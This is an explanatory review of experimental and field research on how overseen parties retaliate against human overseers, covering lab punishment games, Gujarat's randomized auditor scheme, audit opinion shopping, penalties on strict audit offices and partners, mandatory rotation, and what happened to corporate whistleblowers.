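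Messages made a much larger difference. Contributions rose to 15.0 tokens when players who imposed fines could also state how much people should contribute and why. They rose to 15.4 when players who retaliated had to write to the person they were fining. Combining the two kinds of message raised contributions no further. Having to explain retaliation may make people think about how it will look. But many players used these messages to argue for higher contributions, so the rise can't be attributed to restraint alone. A duty to give reasons for dismissing an inspector would work similarly, but managers have more practice than students in finding acceptable reasons.

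Players in these games punish people who have cost them money. Most overseers have no personal stake in the violation, which could make retaliation against them either less tempting or less justified. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis, 2014) tested retaliation against such an outsider in a game with three players who met only once. The second player could take money from the first, and the third could pay to punish the taker. Many takers retaliated when they had the chance, and the threat made the third player much less willing to punish. Surprisingly, takers were no more selfish when they could retaliate than when they couldn't.

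Impartial punishers seem to attract less revenge. Munoz and Nikiforakis (2023) later varied whether the victim or an unaffected third party imposed an identical fine. Fines from victims were 66 percent more likely to provoke retaliation. Survey respondents also considered victims more likely to have ulterior motives, which fits the explanation that people retaliate more when they think the punishment is personal. An overseen party that wants to justify retaliation therefore has a reason to portray its overseer as biased.

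Fear of retaliation may also be strongest where oversight is most needed. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations in the field*, staged violations of everyday norms among strangers in real life. Bystanders did not punish serious violations more than minor ones, and they worried more about a hostile response when the violation was serious.

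Longer games and different decision-makers have not restored the benefits of punishment. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran games of 30 periods, with few limits on who could punish whom, to see whether punishment eventually pays for itself. Where players could retaliate, group earnings did not rise reliably above those in a game with no punishment. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, compared individuals with teams of three who talked before deciding. Punishment had only modest effects in both cases, and the teams' conversations showed that fines and retaliation were mostly emotional reactions, whereas the manager in the economic models punishes only when it pays.

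### When groups choose their members

Fined players lose some tokens but stay in the group, whereas overseers outside the laboratory can lose their positions, and their future colleagues may have a say in whether they get new ones. In *Nobody likes a rat*, Reuben and Stephenson (2013) studied what happens when groups can refuse to admit people who have reported others. Their 2012 working paper describes the experiment in detail.

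The experiment had 192 students in 16 societies of 12, each with four organisations of three people. In each of nine periods, the computer gave every participant a random income between 0 and 300 points, which the other two members of their organisation could see. Participants then stated an income and were paid whatever they stated. Any member could report the organisation to a central authority, which fined everyone in it who had exaggerated three times the overstated amount. Members earned nothing for reporting, and other members' lies did not reduce their earnings.

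Someone with a true income of 100 who claims 300 gains 200 points if the others stay quiet. If one of them reports, the fine is 600 and the liar ends the period with minus 300, which is 400 worse than telling the truth. Each point of exaggeration gains one point if nobody reports and loses two if someone does. Lying raises expected earnings only if the chance of a report is below one in three.

After the third and sixth periods, the computer removed one randomly chosen member from each three-person organisation. In half of the societies, it then assigned these people to organisations at random. In the other half, the remaining members voted on whom to admit, and any one of them could veto a candidate. Voters could see whether the candidate had recently reported anyone, whether the authority had fined the candidate for lying, and the candidate's average stated income. Candidates whom every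 organisation rejected earned nothing for three periods.

With random assignment, 56 percent of lies led to a fine, well above the one-third threshold, and frequent liars earned less than honest participants. Where members voted, only 24 percent of lies led to a fine, and frequent liars earned more than honest participants. Those who reported most earned least, although the last result is only weakly significant.

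Voters vetoed candidates 70 percent of the time if the candidate had reported someone, and 48 percent of the time otherwise. Liars had an obvious reason to reject reporters, but participants who had never lied also rejected them more often, and preferred candidates with suspiciously high stated incomes. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest members expected a large enough gain to tempt them to lie one day, and did not want a reporter around when it did. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and honest voters may simply have disliked informers.

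Voting also produced groups with no oversight. In a fifth of the organisations that chose their members, every member lied in every period from the fourth onwards. This happened in none of the organisations with random assignment. If the same participants had been shuffled at random and had lied just as often, about 4 percent of organisations would have been entirely dishonest.

Voting shut reporters out and let liars gather together. Reuben and Stephenson concluded that it reduced reports mainly by separating honest people from the lies they would have reported, because honest participants responded to a lie of a given size about as strongly in both conditions. The timing suggests that anticipation was at least as important. Readers can use the averages in the working paper to calculate the share of lies that led to a fine in each part of the experiment.

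| | Random assignment | Members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who lied, periods 1–3 | 34% | 52% |
| Lies that led to a fine, periods 1–3 | 66% | 34% |
| Participants who lied, periods 4–9 | 35% | 54% |
| Lies that led to a fine, periods 4–9 | 50% | 18% |

The gap between the two conditions was already 32 percentage points in the first three periods, before anyone had been voted on, and it was no wider afterwards. The prospect of selection therefore seems to have changed behaviour before selection changed any group's membership. Participants knew that votes were coming, so some probably avoided reporting, and others probably lied because they expected colleagues to avoid it. Lying then reduced reporting further, since liars who reported their organisation also incurred a fine. Each condition had only eight societies, so chance differences between the two sets of students may explain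 some of the early gap.

In this experiment, a candidate whom everyone rejected lost only three periods' earnings, worth less than three dollars, and left with the same career prospects as before. Real overseers stand to lose much more, which should make fear stronger. But they also have professional reputations, legal duties and sometimes a strong sense of vocation, which the students did not have in the game. The experiment shows that choosing members can cause groups to report less, but not how much less a profession would report after 20 years of such selection. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes laboratory evidence that even modest rewards make people more likely to report, so the low reporting in these groups isn't fixed by human nature.

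People are also hostile to those who report wrongdoing when they only imagine the situation. In two experiments, Curtis, Robertson, Cockrell and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Ostracism as a Sanction Against Wrongdoers and Whistleblowers*, asked online participants to imagine a workplace where one colleague steals and another reports the theft. Participants rated how moral each act was, how likeable each colleague was, and how willing they would be to ostracize each one. In both experiments, they were more willing to ostracize the whistleblower than the thief.

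Curtis and colleagues also varied whether company policy was clear and whether other employees behaved in the same way. In the first experiment, these details concerned the theft, and they affected how participants judged both fictional colleagues, which in turn affected how willing participants were to shun them. In the second, the details concerned whistleblowing. A clear policy affected participants' judgments of how moral it was to report, but what other employees did had no significant effect. A rule that tells staff to report theft might therefore make reporting seem more proper without making coworkers more accepting of the person who reports. Participants stated only what they would do about fictional colleagues, and people may well treat someone they know more kindly or more harshly.

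### When investors hire the auditor

In the games so far, colleagues retaliate against the overseer. Company auditors face a different danger, because the managers whose accounts they check may be able to replace them. In *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) studied the effects of shifting this power to investors, using laboratory markets in which participants played managers, investors and auditors. Managers hired and fired the auditors in some markets, and investors did in others.

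When investors had the power, auditors violated their independence significantly less often, and the market produced more total value for its participants. Tirole's account of supervisors would predict this, since the auditors no longer depend on the party they check.

The change affected both incentives and selection. An auditor who hopes to be rehired may report differently when the client changes, and investors may replace auditors who have misled them. Both would reduce violations, so the comparison between the markets shows the combined effect of moving the power to hire and fire, but not, by itself, how much each contributed.

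Investors in the laboratory could also choose an auditor easily. Shareholders in a large company are scattered, and each owns too little to spend much time comparing auditors. If they leave the choice to a committee that managers influence, giving shareholders the formal power to choose may not change much. Laboratory experiments also can't settle how real audit markets respond to unwelcome reports.

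### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires many of its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the state's pollution regulator. Under the ordinary system, the factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation may lose the client to a competitor who would not report it.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the regulator on 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new scheme for two years, while the others continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

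The scheme assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could no longer look for a lenient auditor or drop a strict one. It paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool instead of having the factory pay them, so an unwelcome reading did not put their income at risk. The fee was also high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Under the ordinary system, competition had pushed the price of an audit so low that an auditor who did all the required work would have struggled to make money.

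These two changes removed reasons to lie, but an auditor could still save effort by inventing a reading. The researchers sent independent technical teams to measure pollution again at a random sample of the factories soon after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew these backchecks would happen but not where. In the second year, part of the auditors' pay also depended on how close their readings came to the backchecks.

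Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), while independent measurements put the true share at 59 percent. The auditors therefore reported at most about one in eight of the factories that broke the limit. Their readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where an auditor who had measured nothing but needed a plausible number would naturally choose one.

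Under the new scheme, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the ordinary system, or about a fifth of the typical variation in emissions between factories. The factories that polluted most made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues argue that the regulator reserved its serious penalties for extreme violations, which would explain this pattern, because those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

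Actual emissions were lower under the new scheme, but reported emissions were higher because auditors had stopped hiding them. A regulator that judged the reform by the number of violations on file could easily have concluded that pollution had got worse and abandoned the scheme.

The experiment gives strong evidence that the reforms worked as a package, but it doesn't show which part was responsible, because random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and backchecks were all introduced together. If auditors filed false reports mostly because they feared losing clients, random assignment might have been enough. If they lied mainly because honest measurement cost more than factories would pay, the higher fee could have produced most of the improvement, even with factories still choosing their auditors. Or the backchecks alone might have frightened auditors into reporting accurately.

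The effect of accuracy pay can't be cleanly separated from the effects of the other parts of the scheme, even though it started a year later. All the auditors in the scheme got it at once, and by then they had had a year to learn how thorough the backchecks were. Separating the effects would have required several groups of factories, each with a different combination of the parts, and with fewer than 500 factories, each group would have been small.

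A government that leaves out parts of the scheme to save money therefore takes a risk with each omission. Central payment without backchecks, for example, would protect honest and lazy auditors equally. Random assignment also needs an administrator who wants accurate reports and whom the overseen party can't control. Gujarat's factories had a regulator above them, but when the overseen party is the government itself, it may control both the pool that pays the overseers and the office that assigns them.

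The experiment is more informative about selection. Many audit firms worked for factories in both groups during the same period, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firms reported more truthfully at factories in the new scheme than at factories that chose and paid them directly. Honest auditors replacing dishonest ones therefore can't explain the improvement.

This comparison leaves some room for selection within firms, since a firm could send its more careful staff to the factories where it expected backchecks. Two years of the scheme also could not reverse any selection that had happened over a much longer time in the old market. Auditors who refused to invent readings may have left the business years earlier or never entered it, and a permanent scheme might attract them. But better reports in Gujarat did not depend on attracting them, because the remaining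 firms could report truthfully on one factory while still filing false reports for another that paid them directly.

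## Company auditors after critical opinions, and under mandatory rotation

Companies that sell shares to the public choose and pay their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did under the ordinary system. An auditor is an accounting firm that checks a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them for investors. In the United States, a committee of the company's board formally chooses the auditor, and some committees are more independent of the managers than others. About 5 percent of companies change auditors each year, according to Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*.

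Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors may also have to criticize a company's controls over financial reporting, which are the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. The act requires managers to assess these controls and, at larger companies, requires the auditor to publish its own opinion on them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands from the requirement for an auditor's opinion. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would let a material error through, the company has a "material weakness", and the auditor must issue an adverse internal control opinion.

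A less serious flaw is a "significant deficiency", which the auditor reports only to the managers and the audit committee. Deciding whether a flaw is more serious than that takes judgement, so a manager who wants to keep it private can argue that it is only a significant deficiency. Before the act, an auditor who found weak controls could test the accounts more thoroughly and say nothing publicly about the controls.

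Auditors and managers leave many weaknesses in internal controls unreported. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) cites research that found only 32 percent of companies that later had to correct their accounts had disclosed a related weakness at the time. A material error can hardly get into published accounts unless the controls are weak, so most of the other 68 percent probably had a weakness too. But some of their auditors will have missed it rather than kept quiet about it.

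### Clients that shop for an opinion

Companies are more likely to dismiss their auditor after an adverse internal control opinion, though not always as a punishment. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) discusses work by Ettredge and colleagues (2011), who found that these companies also tended to hire higher-quality replacements. A company with weak controls may want a better auditor to help fix them, or at least to show investors that it is trying to.

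Other companies go "opinion shopping", which means keeping or dismissing an auditor according to the opinion they expect from it. Early American studies found little sign that this worked. Companies that changed auditors after a warning that they might not survive were not significantly more likely to get a clean opinion from the new auditor.

*Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) used a different test. Suppose a company in serious trouble has a 90 percent chance of a bad opinion from its present auditor and a 70 percent chance from a new one. Switching improves its chances, but it will probably still get a bad opinion, so a researcher who compares only the opinions before and after the switch will conclude that shopping doesn't work. A study of switches also leaves out companies that shop by keeping a lenient auditor.

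The test therefore estimates each company's chance of a bad opinion if it keeps its auditor and if it hires a new one, whether or not it actually switched. If companies tend to dismiss their auditors when switching lowers that chance and keep them when switching raises it, they are probably shopping for opinions. British companies fitted this pattern closely.

Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, repeated the test on 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals at American companies from 1996 to 1998. Opinion shopping motivated an estimated 17 percent of the dismissals, or about 140. Compared with other dismissals, these came later in the reporting year, when the company could better predict what its auditor would write and a new auditor would have less time to find problems.

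Audit committees were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals. Independent members were then more likely to leave the committees that had disapproved, either because managers removed them or because they didn't want to be associated with the dismissal. So these companies lost some of the directors who might have protected the next auditor.

Newton and colleagues applied the test to internal control opinions, using 11,361 yearly observations of companies from 2005 to 2011. All the companies began the year with an auditor from the "Big Four", the largest audit firms. They would have received more adverse opinions if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to keep or dismiss their auditors. The pattern was stronger in cities where audit firms competed closely for clients, and much clearer among the 85 dismissals in the second half of the reporting year than among the 237 in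 the first half. The evidence was weaker for companies that moved from one Big Four firm to another, which suggests that companies looking for leniency more often found it at smaller firms.

This method infers a motive from predicted opinions, so it can be wrong. If companies often repair their controls in the same year that they change auditors, the new auditors will issue more clean opinions because the controls have improved, and the test may count these auditor changes as shopping. Repairs don't explain the late dismissals very well, because little time was left to make them. Newton and colleagues also found the pattern in 1,124 cases where a company had disclosed no weakness in a year whose accounts later proved wrong. Improved controls are an unlikely explanation for those cases.

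Sometimes, though, a company may switch auditors to get a more accurate opinion. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* applied Lennox's test to American companies that moved between offices of one audit firm from 2000 to 2015, and found that they did get more favorable opinions by moving. But the successful shoppers tended to choose offices that raised few false alarms, and their reported earnings were of higher quality than those of other companies. Lennox's test can't distinguish a company leaving an auditor who wrongly predicts its collapse from one leaving an auditor who is correct.

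Companies can also shop for opinions without changing audit firms, by pressing the firm to replace the engagement partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) found that Chinese companies did this successfully. They had more success if they were economically important to the audit firm. They had less if the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation, perhaps because partners have more of their own money at risk if a bad audit leads to a lawsuit.

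Chen and colleagues also compared the records of the outgoing and incoming partners. Where a company's opinion improved after the change, the incoming partner had a significantly stronger tendency to issue clean opinions. This is a composition effect on a very small scale. The stricter partner may still work at the firm but no longer audits that company.

### Companies that avoid strict offices

An auditor can also lose business from companies it never criticized. *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) tested whether companies with clean internal control opinions avoided audit offices that had issued adverse ones to other companies. The 2019 working paper used 4,996 yearly observations, from 2004 to 2016, of offices with at least four clients. The data came from 885 local offices of 358 audit firms, according to Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their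 own weaknesses*.

The researchers measured each office's growth over the following year, excluding any client that had received an adverse opinion and then left. If an office with 13 clients criticized one and that client left, they counted the office as starting with 12. If it had 12 clients a year later, its growth was zero. Any loss they measured therefore came from other companies.

In the working paper, each adverse opinion lowered an office's growth in clients by 2.2 percentage points and its growth in fees by 6.1 points. The average office lost 4.6 percent of its clients a year, while its fees grew by 5.4 percent. Since an average office had about 13 clients, this means one fewer client for every three or four adverse opinions. The loss is modest, but it is in addition to any criticized clients who leave.

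Colorado State University, where Cowle taught, gives the published article's figures as 2.8 percent lower growth in clients and 4.2 percent lower fees. The effect on clients is somewhat larger than in the 2019 figures, and the effect on fees is smaller. The two sets may not be directly comparable, because the university doesn't specify whether its figures are per opinion.

The penalty was larger when the criticized company was more visible. In the working paper, fee growth was 8.8 points lower if an office had criticized one of its larger clients and 4.9 points lower if it had criticized only smaller ones. The penalty was also larger for more severe weaknesses. By the second year, each adverse opinion lowered client growth by only 0.8 points, a statistically weak result, and by the third year there was no significant effect on clients or fees.

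The published article also reports that offices recovered some of their lost growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions. A strict office therefore has a financial reason to become lenient, and it benefits soon after doing so.

The offices lost growth mostly by failing to win new clients, and companies that did switch seem to have moved towards more lenient offices. Across the working paper's 1,268 cases of a company changing auditors after a clean opinion, each additional 10 points in the old office's rate of adverse opinions went with a rate about 0.8 points lower at the new office. This difference is small, and some of it would arise even if no company shopped for a lenient auditor, since a company that leaves the strictest office in a city can only move to a less strict one.

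For each adverse opinion an office issued, the share of its clients with an above-normal risk of misstated accounts also fell by 1.1 percentage points, from an average of about 25 percent. Cowle and Rowe think that risky companies avoid strict auditors more than companies with sound accounts do. If so, the companies most likely to have misstated accounts end up with more lenient auditors, even if no office changes its standards.

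### Partners who lose their best clients

Audit firms also penalize their own partners. A partner who signs an adverse opinion may have reported what the law requires, but the firm wants to keep the client and can offer it a new partner. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) examined who led American audits before and after such opinions.

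The data covered opinions from January 2017 to December 2020 and changes in partners' work until the end of 2021. Partners were significantly more likely to lose an engagement if they had issued an adverse opinion to any of their clients in the previous year. In the March 2023 working paper, clients of these partners were about 4.4 percent more likely to get a new partner within a year, according to Ho's *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners*. That result is based on 8,111 yearly observations of clients.

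The effect on partners' work was larger. The working paper used 6,514 yearly observations of partners to compare fee growth between those who had issued an adverse opinion and those who had not.

| Clients counted | Average fee per client | Total fees | Amount for an average partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public companies | 9% lower | 14.7% lower | −$480,690 |
| Companies whose auditors must report on controls | 18% lower | 19.6% lower | −$640,920 |
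| Other public companies | 7.9% higher | 5.7% higher | +$186,390 |

These fees go to the firm rather than the partner, but a partner's pay usually depends on the size of their portfolio. An average partner's public clients paid about $3.27 million in total. Partners who issued adverse opinions gained work at the generally less prestigious companies in the last row, but not enough to make up for what they lost.

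The move also changes which companies strict partners oversee. Auditors of the companies in the last row don't have to publish an opinion on controls, so a firm that moves a strict partner to those companies gets fewer adverse opinions. It also keeps an experienced accountant and doesn't have to ask anyone to lower their standards.

In the published article, the consequences were most severe for partners who had criticized clients important to the local office. They were also more severe at firms outside the Big Four, which are probably more anxious to keep clients. The damage to partners' portfolios lasted at least three years, longer than the damage to whole offices' growth. This may be because an office's reputation for being critical fades as it issues new opinions, while a partner who loses an important client doesn't automatically get it back.

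The working paper suggests that this treatment may drive more critical auditors out of the profession, according to CFO Dive. That is a reasonable prediction, but lower fees and different clients do not show that the partners left or became more lenient. Bakke and Rowe (2026), in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, likewise say only that the consequences could discourage future adverse opinions when the evidence warrants them.

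### Innocent explanations

An audit firm might reasonably take clients away from a partner who does poor work, but an adverse internal control opinion usually means that the auditor looked carefully enough to find a problem. Such an opinion mainly embarrasses the company. A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts that its auditor had approved, embarrasses both the company and the auditor, so it is hard to tell whose embarrassment drives clients away.

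Cowle and Rowe controlled for the number of misstatements and restatements at each office and still found lower growth after adverse opinions. They found similar results when they compared each office only with itself in other years, so permanently weak offices are unlikely to explain the pattern.

Perhaps the auditors were the ones avoiding risk. An office that has just dealt with a badly run company may turn down similar clients, which would also make its portfolio safer. Leaving out auditor resignations didn't change the results much, but that check doesn't cover new clients an office declined. The drop in client growth was larger when Cowle and Rowe counted only companies whose internal controls would need an auditor's opinion. These companies had the most reason to avoid a strict auditor, but a cautious office would also have had more reason to turn them down.

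Staff who spend months examining one company's failed controls also have fewer hours to win new business, and large clients with severe weaknesses presumably take the most hours. This could explain part of the lost growth, including why it was concentrated after severe weaknesses. It doesn't explain as easily why companies that switched tended to choose offices with fewer adverse opinions.

Bakke and colleagues have a better way to separate the effect of the client's troubles from that of the partner's report. They compare partners who issue a client's first adverse opinion with partners who take over the client and have to repeat the opinion because the weakness remains. If the client's troubles alone damaged partners' portfolios, both groups should be affected. Only the partners who issued the first adverse opinion were.

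That result may have a more innocent explanation. A control weakness may have existed for years before anyone reported it. If the same partner had previously issued clean opinions, the firm might blame the partner for missing the weakness, but it would have no such reason to blame a successor. Comparing partners who reported a weakness in their first year with a client to those who did so after several clean opinions would help to test this explanation.

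Normal reassignment is a weaker explanation for the partners' losses. American audit partners must leave a client after five years, so some who issue an adverse opinion will soon be due to go. But the results held up when Bakke and colleagues restricted the data to account for these scheduled changes. They also held up when the restrictions accounted for clients that left the firm after an adverse opinion, so the losses weren't just those clients' fees.

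Auditors issued adverse opinions in 16.2 percent of cases in 2005 and 4.6 percent in 2020, according to CFO Dive. The evidence above does not establish that retaliation caused this decline. Companies improved their controls after the 2002 act, and regulators adopted a less demanding auditing standard in 2007. Newton and colleagues also found that opinion shopping was no stronger in 2008–11 than in 2005–07, so it can't easily explain the fall in reported weaknesses over those years.

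### When inspectors check the auditors

Auditors report more weaknesses in companies' internal controls after a regulator criticizes their work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors in the US, inspects samples of each firm's audits and publishes the problems it finds. DeFond and Lennox examined how each audit firm's opinions on internal controls changed from 2010 to 2013 as the share of its inspected audits with deficiencies changed.

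The predicted rate of adverse opinions was 2.0 percent for firms that inspectors had barely criticized (at the 10th percentile) and 5.2 percent for those they had criticized heavily (at the 90th). The firms became more likely to issue adverse opinions to companies whose accounts were in fact wrong, and the inspectors were examining how auditors had gathered evidence rather than which opinion they had chosen, so the firms were not simply issuing adverse opinions to please the inspectors. Audit fees also rose afterwards, at least at the large firms that the PCAOB inspected every year, as we would expect if the audits had become more thorough.

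These were largely the same firms, though some individual partners may have changed, so much of the missing strictness could apparently be restored without replacing the firms. Inspectors found that auditors had tested controls inadequately in 17 percent of the audits examined, but had failed to assess the seriousness of a known weakness in only 2 percent. Auditors therefore seem to have erred more often by testing too little than by explaining away what they had found. An auditor who fears a client's reaction can do either, but insufficient testing is much easier to pass off as an honest attempt to save effort.

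Inspections work against the client's pressure by giving auditors something else to fear. Bad inspection results reduce auditors' pay and their chances of promotion.

### What a fixed term removes

Mandatory rotation weakens an auditor's incentive to please a client in order to keep it. Suppose an audit firm earns $200,000 in profit a year from a client, and an adverse opinion raises the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points. If the firm would otherwise keep the client for ten more years, it expects to lose $400,000 by honestly issuing an adverse opinion (0.2 × $200,000 × 10). With only two years of a fixed term left, the expected loss is $80,000. In the final audit, the expected loss is zero because the client must change auditors whatever the opinion.

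A term limit has to come with protection against early dismissal. If the rule only caps an auditor's service at five years, the company can still dismiss an auditor that reports a weakness in the first year.

Some countries require rotation of only the audit partner, and others of the whole firm. Under partner rotation, the firm still wants to keep the client and decides which clients the partner gets next. A partner in the final year with a company may therefore still have a good deal to fear from colleagues, even with nothing left to fear from the company. Firm rotation also removes the firm's interest in keeping the client. European Union rules have required firm rotation since 2016, normally after ten years, although countries can allow much longer terms if the company puts the audit out to tender. The PCAOB considered firm rotation in 2011 but dropped the idea in 2013 after strong opposition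 from companies and politicians.

The usual objection to mandatory rotation is that it removes an auditor who has learned over years where a company's accounts are unreliable and which explanations to distrust. The new auditor has to learn this from people who may prefer not to reveal it.

In China, audits improved around the time of partner rotation. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used data that outsiders normally can't see on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. The sample had 6,341 yearly observations of companies from 2006 to 2010, according to CUHK Business School in Hong Kong. Partners required corrections significantly more often in their last year before mandatory rotation, and their successors did so more often in their first year.

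The increase in corrections in a partner's final year is what we would expect if partners no longer needed to please the client. But Lennox and colleagues favour the explanation that partners correct the accounts because a colleague is about to read their files. Both changes happen in the same year, so the timing can't show which one explains the increase. A term limit might have less effect if no successor examined the old work. ACCA (2018), an association of accountants, reports no sign that the new partners reversed their predecessors' final-year corrections, which suggests that the two partners weren't merely disagreeing about how to present the same figures.

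American results are less encouraging about rotation. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used confidential PCAOB data from 2008 to 2014. The data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor. The paper found that, on average, audit quality did not decline as partners stayed longer with a client, and it found little evidence that new partners brought the benefits of a fresh look.

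Rotation had drawbacks for audit firms, which spent more hours on the audit and charged lower fees after a new partner took over. Both changes reversed as the partner gained experience. Firms also used "shadowing", in which the next partner follows the audit before taking charge. This preserves knowledge of the client, but a successor who has spent a year learning the current partner's approach may be less independent.

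The American and Chinese findings could both be correct. American audit firms already faced PCAOB inspections, so their partners had reason to fear that someone would read their files even without rotation. The Chinese data also included corrections that never appear in published accounts, which may reveal changes in quality that other measures miss. An average over thousands of routine audits might hide a benefit of rotation in the few where a partner has found something serious.

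Neither study tested firm rotation. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), an earlier version of the American paper, found that changes of audit firm and early changes of partner were more disruptive than scheduled partner rotation, and more likely to affect audit quality. However, many of those changes happened because something had gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to the effects of mandatory firm rotation.

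### When the company picks the successor

Mandatory rotation limits what an auditor can lose from its present client, but it doesn't remove the pressure to please prospective clients, and may increase it. For example, an audit firm with 20 clients, in a market where 5 percent of companies change auditors each year, has to win one new client a year to stay the same size. If every company had to change auditors every five years, the firm would have to win four a year. Companies choosing an auditor can see how many adverse opinions the firm has issued, so the penalty that Cowle and Rowe found would apply to far more of its business.

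A strict auditor would still be safe from losing its current client in the final year of its term, but other companies would see that year's opinion as the latest evidence of how strict it is. If companies prefer lenient auditors, they will replace one lenient firm with another every five years, and strict firms will slowly lose market share even though no client dismisses them early.

Mandatory rotation also helps companies hide their reasons for replacing an auditor they already wanted to drop. When the PCAOB was considering rotation, a former chief executive of Deloitte warned that companies could disguise opinion shopping as a change the rules required. Audit firms had their own reasons to oppose rotation, but the point is sound. Without a fixed term, a company that drops its auditor after a critical opinion has to announce an unusual decision, and investors can ask why.

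Partner rotation has the same weakness if the client can influence which partner comes next. Research on China describes several ways around the rule. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that a partner could return to a former client after a two-year break. The old partner was more likely to return if the company had faced larger audit corrections just before the break ended, and returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favourably. A company that found the temporary partner too strict could therefore hope to get the old one back, and the temporary partner had less reason to be strict.

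*Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) found that partners could get around the limit on their tenure by stepping down voluntarily and coming back later. The partners who filled in for them did not carry out better audits, unlike the incoming partners in the earlier study of mandatory rotation. A replacement who expects to hand the client back to a colleague has little reason to upset the client or the colleague.

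A longer ban on returning would close this gap, and a guaranteed minimum term would deter early dismissals. Bakke and Rowe also suggest that regulators and audit committees monitor how firms reassign partners after adverse opinions. Fixed terms would make that monitoring easier, since a partner who leaves after two years of a five-year term stands out. But a company that chooses from a list of willing candidates can still look for the one least likely to cause trouble. Removing that advantage would require someone else to choose the successor, as in the Gujarat scheme.

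## Whistleblowers: surveys, case collections and changes in the law

Unlike auditors, whose job is to examine accounts, employees who expose a fraud have usually come across it while doing other work. They become overseers only when they report it. They also have more to lose, because most have only one employer, while an auditor has many clients.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, because a fraud big enough to move a company's share price nearly always attracts one. They kept only companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million, along with a few that seemed to be about bad luck rather than deception. Almost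 all the remaining companies settled without admitting anything, so the frauds are still allegations.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had first exposed the fraud. For example, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's managers or directors exposed the fraud. Employees accounted for 17 percent of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5 percent, and financial analysts, journalists and industry regulators for 13 or 14 percent each. Auditors accounted for 10.5 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American share-market regulator, for 7 percent.

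### What happened to the people who spoke

Dyck and colleagues examined 27 cases in which an employee blew the whistle. Ten of the employees stayed anonymous. In 82 percent of the other cases (about 14 of 17), the employee "was fired, quit under duress, or had significantly altered responsibilities". In the paper's introduction, Dyck and colleagues write only that the employees alleged this.

The figure includes some people who hardly fit the usual picture of a punished whistleblower. One, the new chief executive of the telecoms company ICG, forced it to reveal its problems, resigned and was running another company within a year. Another, a vice president of HealthSouth, received a 27-month sentence. If neither case counts as retaliation, the figure falls to about 12 out of 17. Five of the named employees sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether these employees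 had been fired for reporting or had reported in revenge for being fired.

There is also no comparison group for the employees. This matters because when a company collapses after a fraud comes to light, staff who never reported anything lose their jobs too. Dyck and colleagues could compare whistleblowers in three other professions with similar people who had kept quiet.

| Who exposed the fraud | What happened afterwards | Whistleblowers | Comparison group |
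|---|---|---|---|
| Named employees | Lost the job or much of its responsibility | 82% | None |
| Auditors | Lost the client | 50% | 15% |
| Financial analysts | Lost a top ranking within two years | 22% | 50% |
| Journalists | Moved to a worse job within three years | 6% | 26% |

The whistleblowing auditors were compared with auditors of companies whose frauds some other outsider had exposed. The analysts were compared with others covering the same companies, and the journalists with others in similar positions at the same publications. The whistleblowers included only 16 auditors, 20 analysts and 17 journalists. The analysts' advantage was statistically significant only after adjusting for their experience and the company they covered.

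Even so, the pattern makes sense, because the overseen company can dismiss its employees and its auditor but doesn't employ the journalists and analysts who write about it. When a Fortune reporter was preparing a sceptical article about Enron, three of the company's executives flew to New York and tried unsuccessfully to persuade her editors that she was wrong.

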